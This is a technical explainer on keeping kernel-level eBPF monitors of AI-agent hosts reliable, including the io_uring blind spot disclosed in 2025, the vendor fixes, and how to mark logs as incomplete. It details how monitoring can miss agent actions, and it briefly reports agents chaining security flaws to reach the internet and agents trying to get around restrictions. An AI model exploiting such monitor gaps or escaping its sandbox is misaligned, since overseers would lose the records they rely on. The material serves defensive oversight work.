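io_uring is a young part of the kernel, so its tracepoints might be unusually unstable. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Unstable Foundations of eBPF-Based Kernel Extensions*, measured the problem more broadly. Their tool, DepSurf, extracts the functions, data structures, tracepoints and system calls from a compiled kernel and compares them with those an eBPF program needs. They collected 25 Ubuntu kernels, covering 17 versions over eight years and five processor architectures.

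The table gives the changes between Ubuntu's long-term support releases, which come out every two years. The figures for functions and tracepoints are the highest for any pair of releases, and those for LSM hooks are averages.

| Part of the kernel | Added | Removed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Tracepoints | 39% | 5% | 16% |
| LSM hooks | 9% | 2% | Not given |

The kernel has more than 150 LSM hooks, and an average release adds about 14 and removes three. LSM hooks are a more stable basis for a monitor than tracepoints.

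Zhong and colleagues then examined 53 eBPF programs and found that 44 (83 percent) depended on something that was missing or different in at least one kernel. The share that fails on any given machine may be lower, because the comparison covers many old kernels and several architectures, and some programs try a second hook if the first is unavailable. All but one of the programs came from a single collection of performance tools. The exception, a security monitor, depended on 67 kernel functions, 13 tracepoints and 446 system calls, far more than most of the other programs. A broad watch list therefore improves coverage but takes more work to maintain.

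### Errors at startup and silent failures

A mismatch can lead to three different results.

| Result | Typical cause | How an operator can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't load or attach | The kernel lacks a function, tracepoint or data field | An error at startup |
| The monitor records wrong data | A function takes different arguments | Compare records with known operations |
| The monitor misses some events | The compiler changed only some uses of a function | Count known operations through each interface |

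For example, the kernel function that renames files once took six separate arguments, but developers replaced them with one structure. A program written for the old version can still attach to the function, but it will then read unrelated data where it expects details of the file. The log will still contain an entry for every rename, so counting events won't reveal the fault.

Monitors often miss events because of inlining, in which a compiler copies a function's code into the places that use it. If the compiler does this everywhere, the function disappears and a monitoring program can't attach to it. But for about 11 percent of functions, the compiler inlines some uses and leaves others as ordinary calls. Zhong and colleagues found one such function that flushes files to disk. A program attached to it records flushes from Linux's older asynchronous facility but misses those made through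 the ordinary system call. A test that used only one of these routes could therefore score the program at 100 percent or zero, depending on the route.

Two kernels with the same version number can also differ. The Azure build of Ubuntu's Linux 5.4 lacked 39 of the 752 tracepoints in the general build and had 26 that the general build lacked. Several architectures, including x86, don't support tracing 32-bit system calls, so a monitor needs another way to record 32-bit programs, or the operator has to block them.

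Even an obvious error can take a long time to repair. The performance tool biotop measures storage delays by attaching to two kernel functions. Developers marked both functions for inlining in a change for Linux 5.16, so biotop could no longer attach to them. The new kernel came out three months later and reached Fedora, a major distribution, four months after that. A user reported the error after another five months, a year after the change. The first repair failed because the compiler had also inlined one of the replacement functions. Kernel developers eventually added two tracepoints, and a Fedora release with the repair arrived about two years after the change. Kernels released in the meantime remained incompatible with biotop.

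Biotop produced an error each time someone started it. An incomplete log produces no error, so people could take even longer to notice the problem. Zhong and colleagues argue that an automatic check before the kernel's release could have shortened the delay considerably.

DepSurf is fast enough for such a check. It takes about 104 seconds to process a kernel and less than a second to examine a program. However, it can't detect a function that keeps its name and arguments but behaves differently, such as an LSM hook that the kernel now calls at another time. An operator still needs coverage tests to find those changes.

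### A routine for kernel upgrades

An operator can combine these checks into a routine that starts when a new kernel becomes available and finishes before any agent runs on it.

1. **Read the release notes.** LWN publishes summaries of each version's changes, and the KernelNewbies site has a page for each release. The reviewer should look for new system calls, io_uring operations, LSM hooks, and new ways to run code. Notes can omit details, so the reviewer should also compare the lists of system calls and io_uring operations in the old and new kernel source.
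2. **Update the inventory.** Each new interface gets an owner and a decision to observe it, block it or accept the gap. The decision to accept should have an expiry date.
3. **Check the monitor's dependencies.** DepSurf or a similar tool can compare the monitor's eBPF programs with the exact kernel package. The reviewer should also compare the saved tracepoint formats.
4. **Rerun the coverage tests.** They should run on the new kernel and check the contents of records as well as their number.
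5. **Test the alarm for failed attachments.** The tester deliberately prevents one hook from attaching and confirms that an alert reaches the right person.
6. **Upgrade a few machines first.** The operator compares their event counts and dropped events with those of machines on the old kernel that do similar work.

The alarm in step 5 needs a list of the hooks that should be active. At startup and at regular intervals, a separate program compares this list with the hooks that are attached. It should treat a fallback to simple counts as a failure, even though the monitor is still running. For agents with access to sensitive data, the launcher can block a session from starting until all required hooks are active.

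The decision to upgrade should depend on the coverage of each interface, not the average. If cᵢ(old) and cᵢ(new) are the results for interface i on the two kernels, the operator upgrades only when, for every interface the monitor already covers:

cᵢ(new) ≥ cᵢ(old)

Each new interface must also have either a successful coverage test or a tested refusal. The following results are for an imagined operator.

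| Interface | Old kernel | New kernel | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| openat2 | 100% | 100% | None |
| Network connections by system call | 100% | 100% | None |
| Writing through io_uring | 100% | 0% | Update the monitor, or block io_uring |
| A new io_uring operation | Absent | Untested | Block it, or add a test |

On the new kernel, the monitor still receives an event for each write through io_uring but can't identify the file, so none of these events counts as a correct record. The operator delays the upgrade until the monitor's developers release a new version. If the agents don't need io_uring, the operator can block it and upgrade immediately. The filters in Linux 7.0 would let the operator block only the new operation.

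Delaying a kernel upgrade also delays the security fixes it contains. An operator can reduce this risk by staying on an older series that still receives fixes. Linux 5.16 came out in January 2022, and LWN listed updates for seven older series, all released two days later. If an urgent fix is available only in the new kernel, the operator can install that kernel and block the interfaces that failed the test, or stop the affected agents until the monitor is ready. Running a kernel with a serious known flaw to keep logs complete would usually not be worth the risk, since an attacker who gained control of the kernel could also disable the monitor.

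Older kernels also cause problems for monitors. The Linux Plumbers Conference talk *Is Upstream Really Enough?* (2025) listed diverging kernel versions and incompatible verifiers among the problems of using eBPF on systems with long-term support. A new monitor release may not load on an old kernel, so the operator should run the same tests before upgrading the monitor.

Small kernel updates need the tests too. During Chowdhury's measurements, the cloud provider's kernel moved from one build of Linux 6.17 to a later one, so some of the results come from each build. An operator should turn off automatic kernel updates on machines that run agents, or try each update on a test machine first. For a minor update that adds no interfaces, the dependency check and the coverage tests are usually enough, and both can run unattended unless one fails.

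## Responding when a gap is made public

Upgrade reviews and coverage tests won't find every blind spot before an outsider does. On 24 April 2025, the Israeli security firm ARMO announced that several monitors that relied on system calls had failed to detect a demonstration program using io_uring. The makers of those monitors had to respond within days, and operators had to work out what was missing from their logs and for how long.

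The technique was already public. According to Security Boulevard's *ARMO* (2025), the firm's researchers had read about it two years earlier in a blog post by an analyst at Form3, a payment technology company. Schneier (2025), in *New Linux Rootkit*, called the announcement self-serving because ARMO has a product that it claims blocks such attacks. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of phrases like "massive security loophole", but the finding was sound, since Falco and Sysdig both confirmed it for their own software.

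### What the vendors and projects did

Sysdig, which sells monitoring products and rules for Falco, published *Detecting and Mitigating io_uring Abuse for Malware Evasion* (Clark, 2025) the next day. It announced a rule that raises an alert when an unusual program makes io_uring calls, and explained which of Sysdig's existing checks still worked. Rules that detect program starts still worked, because io_uring can't start a program. So did the checks for malware and new executables, which use fanotify, a kernel facility that notifies software of file operations. Some rules that relied on system calls to detect file or network operations did not work. This explanation was probably more useful to customers than the new rule, because they could compare it with the rules they depended on.

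Falco's advisory, GHSA-7cq5-h4p2-h37p, covers anyone who runs Falco on Linux 5.1 or later without blocking io_uring. According to Falco, the software could already record the three io_uring system calls, but not the individual operations, such as opening a file or connecting to another machine. The fix is a plugin called krsi, which requires Falco 0.40 or later and uses eBPF to collect events from io_uring and from LSM hooks. Operators who don't want the plugin can turn off io_uring or write their own rules for the three calls.

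*Registered Plugins*, in the Falco 0.43 documentation, lists krsi as a separate plugin, so an operator who upgrades Falco still has to enable krsi and confirm that it is running.

CrowdStrike had also rolled out a fix, according to RedGem's *Linux io_uring PoC Rootkit Bypasses System Call-Based Threat Detection Tools*, a repost of a news article from the day of the disclosure. Customers would need more detail, including which versions contain the fix and which operations it records.

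Tetragon's coverage depended on its configuration. A Register article quoted on Slashdot listed it among the tools that missed the demonstration with default settings. InfoQ's *Linux Security Tools Bypassed by io_uring Rootkit Technique, ARMO Research Reveals* (2025) noted that some tools needed special configuration. The security_file_permission policy that Tetragon's documentation recommends covers reads made through io_uring. Two operators running the same version of Tetragon could therefore have had very different coverage, so knowing the version isn't enough to determine whether a particular machine was exposed.

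### Alerts on the use of an interface

A rule like Sysdig's is quick to write because it needs only a system call that the monitor already observes. Its alert identifies the program that created a ring and when, but the monitor still doesn't record what the program does through the ring, such as which files it opens or which machines it contacts. If a script creates a ring and opens 300 files through it, the operator gets one alert and no record of the files opened.

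The alert may also arrive too late to prevent harm. At 1,000 requests a second, a program could make 300,000 requests in the five minutes it takes someone to respond. An operator can reduce this number by having the alert stop the agent's session automatically, but then a false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Clark's rule is meant to limit false alarms by flagging only abnormal programs, so somebody has to maintain a list of normal ones. Such a list would be hard to maintain for coding agents, which routinely compile and run new programs.

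If no approved software uses io_uring, blocking it is usually better than just alerting on its use, because a refused call still leaves a warning and the program can't do anything through the interface.

### Was the kernel or the monitor at fault?

Kernel developers deserve some of the blame because they were slow to add audit support to io_uring and merged command passthrough without a hook. Developers were still arguing over responsibility three months before ARMO's announcement, when one proposed an LSM hook that would let security modules block io_uring entirely. Schaufler objected that the io_uring developers could then "easily deflect any responsibility for safely interacting with LSMs". Moore disagreed, and Schaufler conceded that his concern might be paranoia.

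However, the kernel already offered what the monitors needed for ordinary file and network operations. The steps for users in Falco's advisory include upgrading Falco and enabling a plugin, but not installing a new kernel. Another monitor, Kunai, could also record io_uring operations, which its presenters planned to demonstrate in a June 2025 talk, BSidesLuxembourg's *Kunai vs io_uring* (2025). Axboe took a similar position in June 2026 about a different gap, in a security module, agreeing that the fix belonged in the module and advising its developers to look at the hooks that had existed when the module was merged.

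By 2025, the monitors' developers were mostly at fault for missing the operations in Falco's advisory, because eBPF programs had been able to attach to LSM hooks since 2020 and the technique had been public for about two years. The kernel's developers bear more responsibility for the years without audit records and for any operation that still lacks a suitable hook.

An operator's response depends on whether the kernel already has a hook for the interface. If it does and the monitor isn't using it, a new policy or plugin may close the gap within days. If it doesn't, the operator may have to wait months for a release that adds one, and should plan to keep the interface blocked until then.

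### An agent already has access

Clark and the Falco advisory both point out that an intruder has to gain access to a machine before using io_uring to avoid a monitor. The advisory adds that Falco will still detect the intrusion. This is a reasonable point for an ordinary server, where an outsider might exploit a web application and start a shell from it. A monitor can record the shell even if it misses what happens afterward.

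An AI agent's operator gives it the right to run code, so it doesn't have to break in. The Stack reports a talk in which Bhardwaj of OpenAI described the simplest arrangement, where the model's commands run as new processes on the host and interact directly with its kernel. When such an agent starts a script, the monitor records exactly what the operator expects.

The agent could misuse this access because of malicious instructions on a web page, or because the model tries to get around a restriction. The *shirudo* slides by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki quote a technical report on an incident in which agents chained several new security flaws to reach the internet. Operators shouldn't assume that an agent will use only the interfaces its tools normally use.

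Clark's related point, that a program must call io_uring before it can hide anything, does apply to agents. It leaves the monitor with fewer chances, though. Suppose a monitor has a 70 percent chance of detecting a break-in and a 50 percent chance of flagging a suspicious ring. If the two are independent, the chance that it detects at least one is:

1 − (0.3 × 0.5) = 85 percent

For an agent there is no break-in to detect, so the chance is only 50 percent.

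### Checking exposure and closing the interface

After a disclosure, the operator should first extend the retention period of every log that might be relevant, because old records may expire during the investigation. The interface inventory then shows which machines need attention. The table is for a hypothetical operator with 400 machines.

| Where the agents run | Machines | Can agents use io_uring? | Action on the first day |
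|---|---|---|---|
| Containers with Docker's default profile | 250 | No | Confirm the refusal with a test |
| Containers with an exception for a database | 90 | Yes | Remove the exception, or stop the agents if they need that database |
| Directly on the host | 60 | Yes | Turn off io_uring on the host |

The operator has 150 exposed machines, but without the inventory, someone might have assumed that Docker's profile protected all 400. The last group is easy to overlook. trackr.live's *io_uring Reads Your Files and Opens Sockets Without Calling the Syscalls* points out that container defaults don't restrict processes on the host.

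Some kernels older than Linux 6.6 also have the host-wide setting that disables io_uring. Ubuntu released it for Focal and Jammy, its 2020 and 2022 long-term releases, according to Launchpad's *allow io_uring to be disabled in runtime*. Before using the setting, the operator should check that no approved program on the host depends on io_uring.

The setting blocks new use of io_uring but doesn't end existing use, according to trackr.live. So the operator also has to restart the agents' sessions and any background programs they started. Otherwise, a program that created its ring before the change could keep using it for weeks.

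### Shirudo as a temporary restriction

On 23 November 2026, Cisco and OpenAI released Shirudo, an open-source tool for protecting running Linux systems. It is mainly meant to stop attackers from exploiting a flaw until the operator can install a patch. Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo* explains that a mitigation can block a path, replace faulty code, or add the visibility needed to detect an attack. Each mitigation is a small signed program, and many attach to kernel hooks through eBPF without a reboot.

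Shirudo's developers haven't published a restriction for io_uring, but the tool should be able to enforce one. Fastabend and colleagues describe a comparable case, where blocking socket creation mitigates a kernel flaw called CopyFail. The existing setting is an easier way to turn off io_uring, but Shirudo could be more useful for a narrower restriction, such as refusing one kind of file access on a machine whose database needs io_uring. A program at an LSM hook runs for each operation, so it could also restrict rings that already exist.

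The main appeal of using eBPF programs at LSM hooks is speed. According to the slides, a company that updates its servers on a four-week cycle used them to mitigate CopyFail on all its servers in 26 to 30 hours.

Shirudo has several drawbacks for this purpose:

- **Requirements.** Production use needs a kernel with Shirudo's own patches and a TPM 2.0 security chip, according to Zorz (2026), in *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo*. An operator who hasn't prepared the machines beforehand can't use it in an emergency.
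- **Maturity.** Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems*, describes it as not yet ready for production. The makers themselves ran the test that accompanied the launch, in which a mitigation blocked an attack on a search server.
- **Effect on the monitor.** After startup, Shirudo accepts eBPF programs only through signed loaders, according to Bisi (2026), in *Shirudo*. Many monitors consist of eBPF programs, so the operator has to test that the monitor can still load.
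- **Side effects.** In an experiment with 489 serious vulnerabilities, language models wrote detectors, of which 317 loaded and passed their checks. The developers had verified only 30 mitigations, and these often had to block more than the flaw itself, which can disrupt legitimate work.

An operator who already runs Shirudo would also have reliable dates for when each restriction was in force, because the security chip records when each mitigation loaded and unloaded.

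### Installing and testing the fix

The interface should stay closed until the fix passes a coverage test on the production kernel. For Falco, the test should separately cover opening a file, making a connection and creating a symbolic link, because the advisory lists all three. If the agents don't need io_uring, the operator can install the fix and still leave the interface closed. The fix then serves as a backup if someone later makes an exception.

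### Marking earlier logs as incomplete

A fix only affects records made after its installation. The operator also needs to mark the period when an agent could have used the interface without the monitor recording it:

start = the later of k and a

end = the earlier of c and f

Here k is the date the machine got a kernel with the interface, a is the date of the first agent session, c is the date the operator closed the interface and ended existing use, and f is the date the fix passed its test.

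For example, a machine might have received its kernel on 10 March 2023 and run its first agent on 1 September 2024. The operator closed io_uring on 26 April 2025, and the fix passed its test on 9 May. The incomplete period runs from 1 September 2024 to 26 April 2025, which is 237 days, whereas counting from ARMO's announcement would give only two days.

The mark should be a note attached to the logs, with the original entries left unchanged. It should also appear when someone searches the affected period, because an investigator two years later may not know about the disclosure.

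| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Interface | io_uring |
| Machines | The 60 that run agents directly on the host |
| Period | 1 September 2024 to 26 April 2025 |
| Missing | File and network operations made through io_uring |
| Still complete | Program starts; file and network operations made by ordinary system calls |
| Evidence | Kernel installation records, the first agent session, the closing date and the test report |

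Existing log entries remain valid, but a missing entry is now weaker evidence that an event didn't happen. Before the gap was known, an investigator may have concluded from the lack of a log entry that an agent never opened a payroll file. The log now supports only the narrower conclusion that the agent didn't open the file through an interface the monitor covered. The operator should reopen past investigations that relied on missing entries, starting with those that involved the most sensitive data.

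Old records of ring creation can greatly reduce this work. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, 202 created a ring. If the monitor stored every io_uring_setup call and dropped no events, the records of the other 9,798 sessions are complete for this interface, unless one of those sessions used a ring that another program had created. Falco could record these calls before the disclosure, but this helps only operators whose rules saved them.

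### Independent records of the period

For the remaining sessions, the operator can look for other evidence of what happened. That evidence is useful only if it would have been recorded even when a program used io_uring.

| Record | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from a network gateway or a receiving server | Destination, time and amount of data | No evidence of local work |
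| Stored fanotify events | File operations, including those made through io_uring | Covers only the events that the software kept |
| Linux audit records from 5.16 or later | Some individual io_uring operations | Excludes reads; many machines switch auditing off |
| Backups and disk snapshots | Files that changed between two copies | No evidence of which program changed them, or of files that it only read |
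| Application trace | The command that started a program | No evidence of what the program did next |

A second log made from system calls would have the same gap. Falco Captures, which CNCF (2025) announced in November, saves a trail of system calls whenever a rule triggers. It can help explain an alert, but it can't fill in missing io_uring operations. Prempti, Falco's check on coding agents' tool calls, also keeps an audit trail, which would be a separate source of evidence after a future disclosure.

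An operator can narrow down what happened by combining sources. For example, a gateway log might show that a machine sent 40 MB to an unfamiliar address at 14:05, when one agent session was active and the monitor recorded no connection. The application trace could then show which script was running. Neither record would show which files the script sent, but the operator could list the files it had permission to read.

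Some sessions will have no independent records, so the operator should base its response to them on what the agent could have reached. Replacing the passwords and access keys on a machine is usually a small burden compared with the harm if an agent copied them. Customer data is harder to deal with because nobody can withdraw a copy that has left the machine, and the operator may have to tell customers or regulators that it can't rule out a disclosure.
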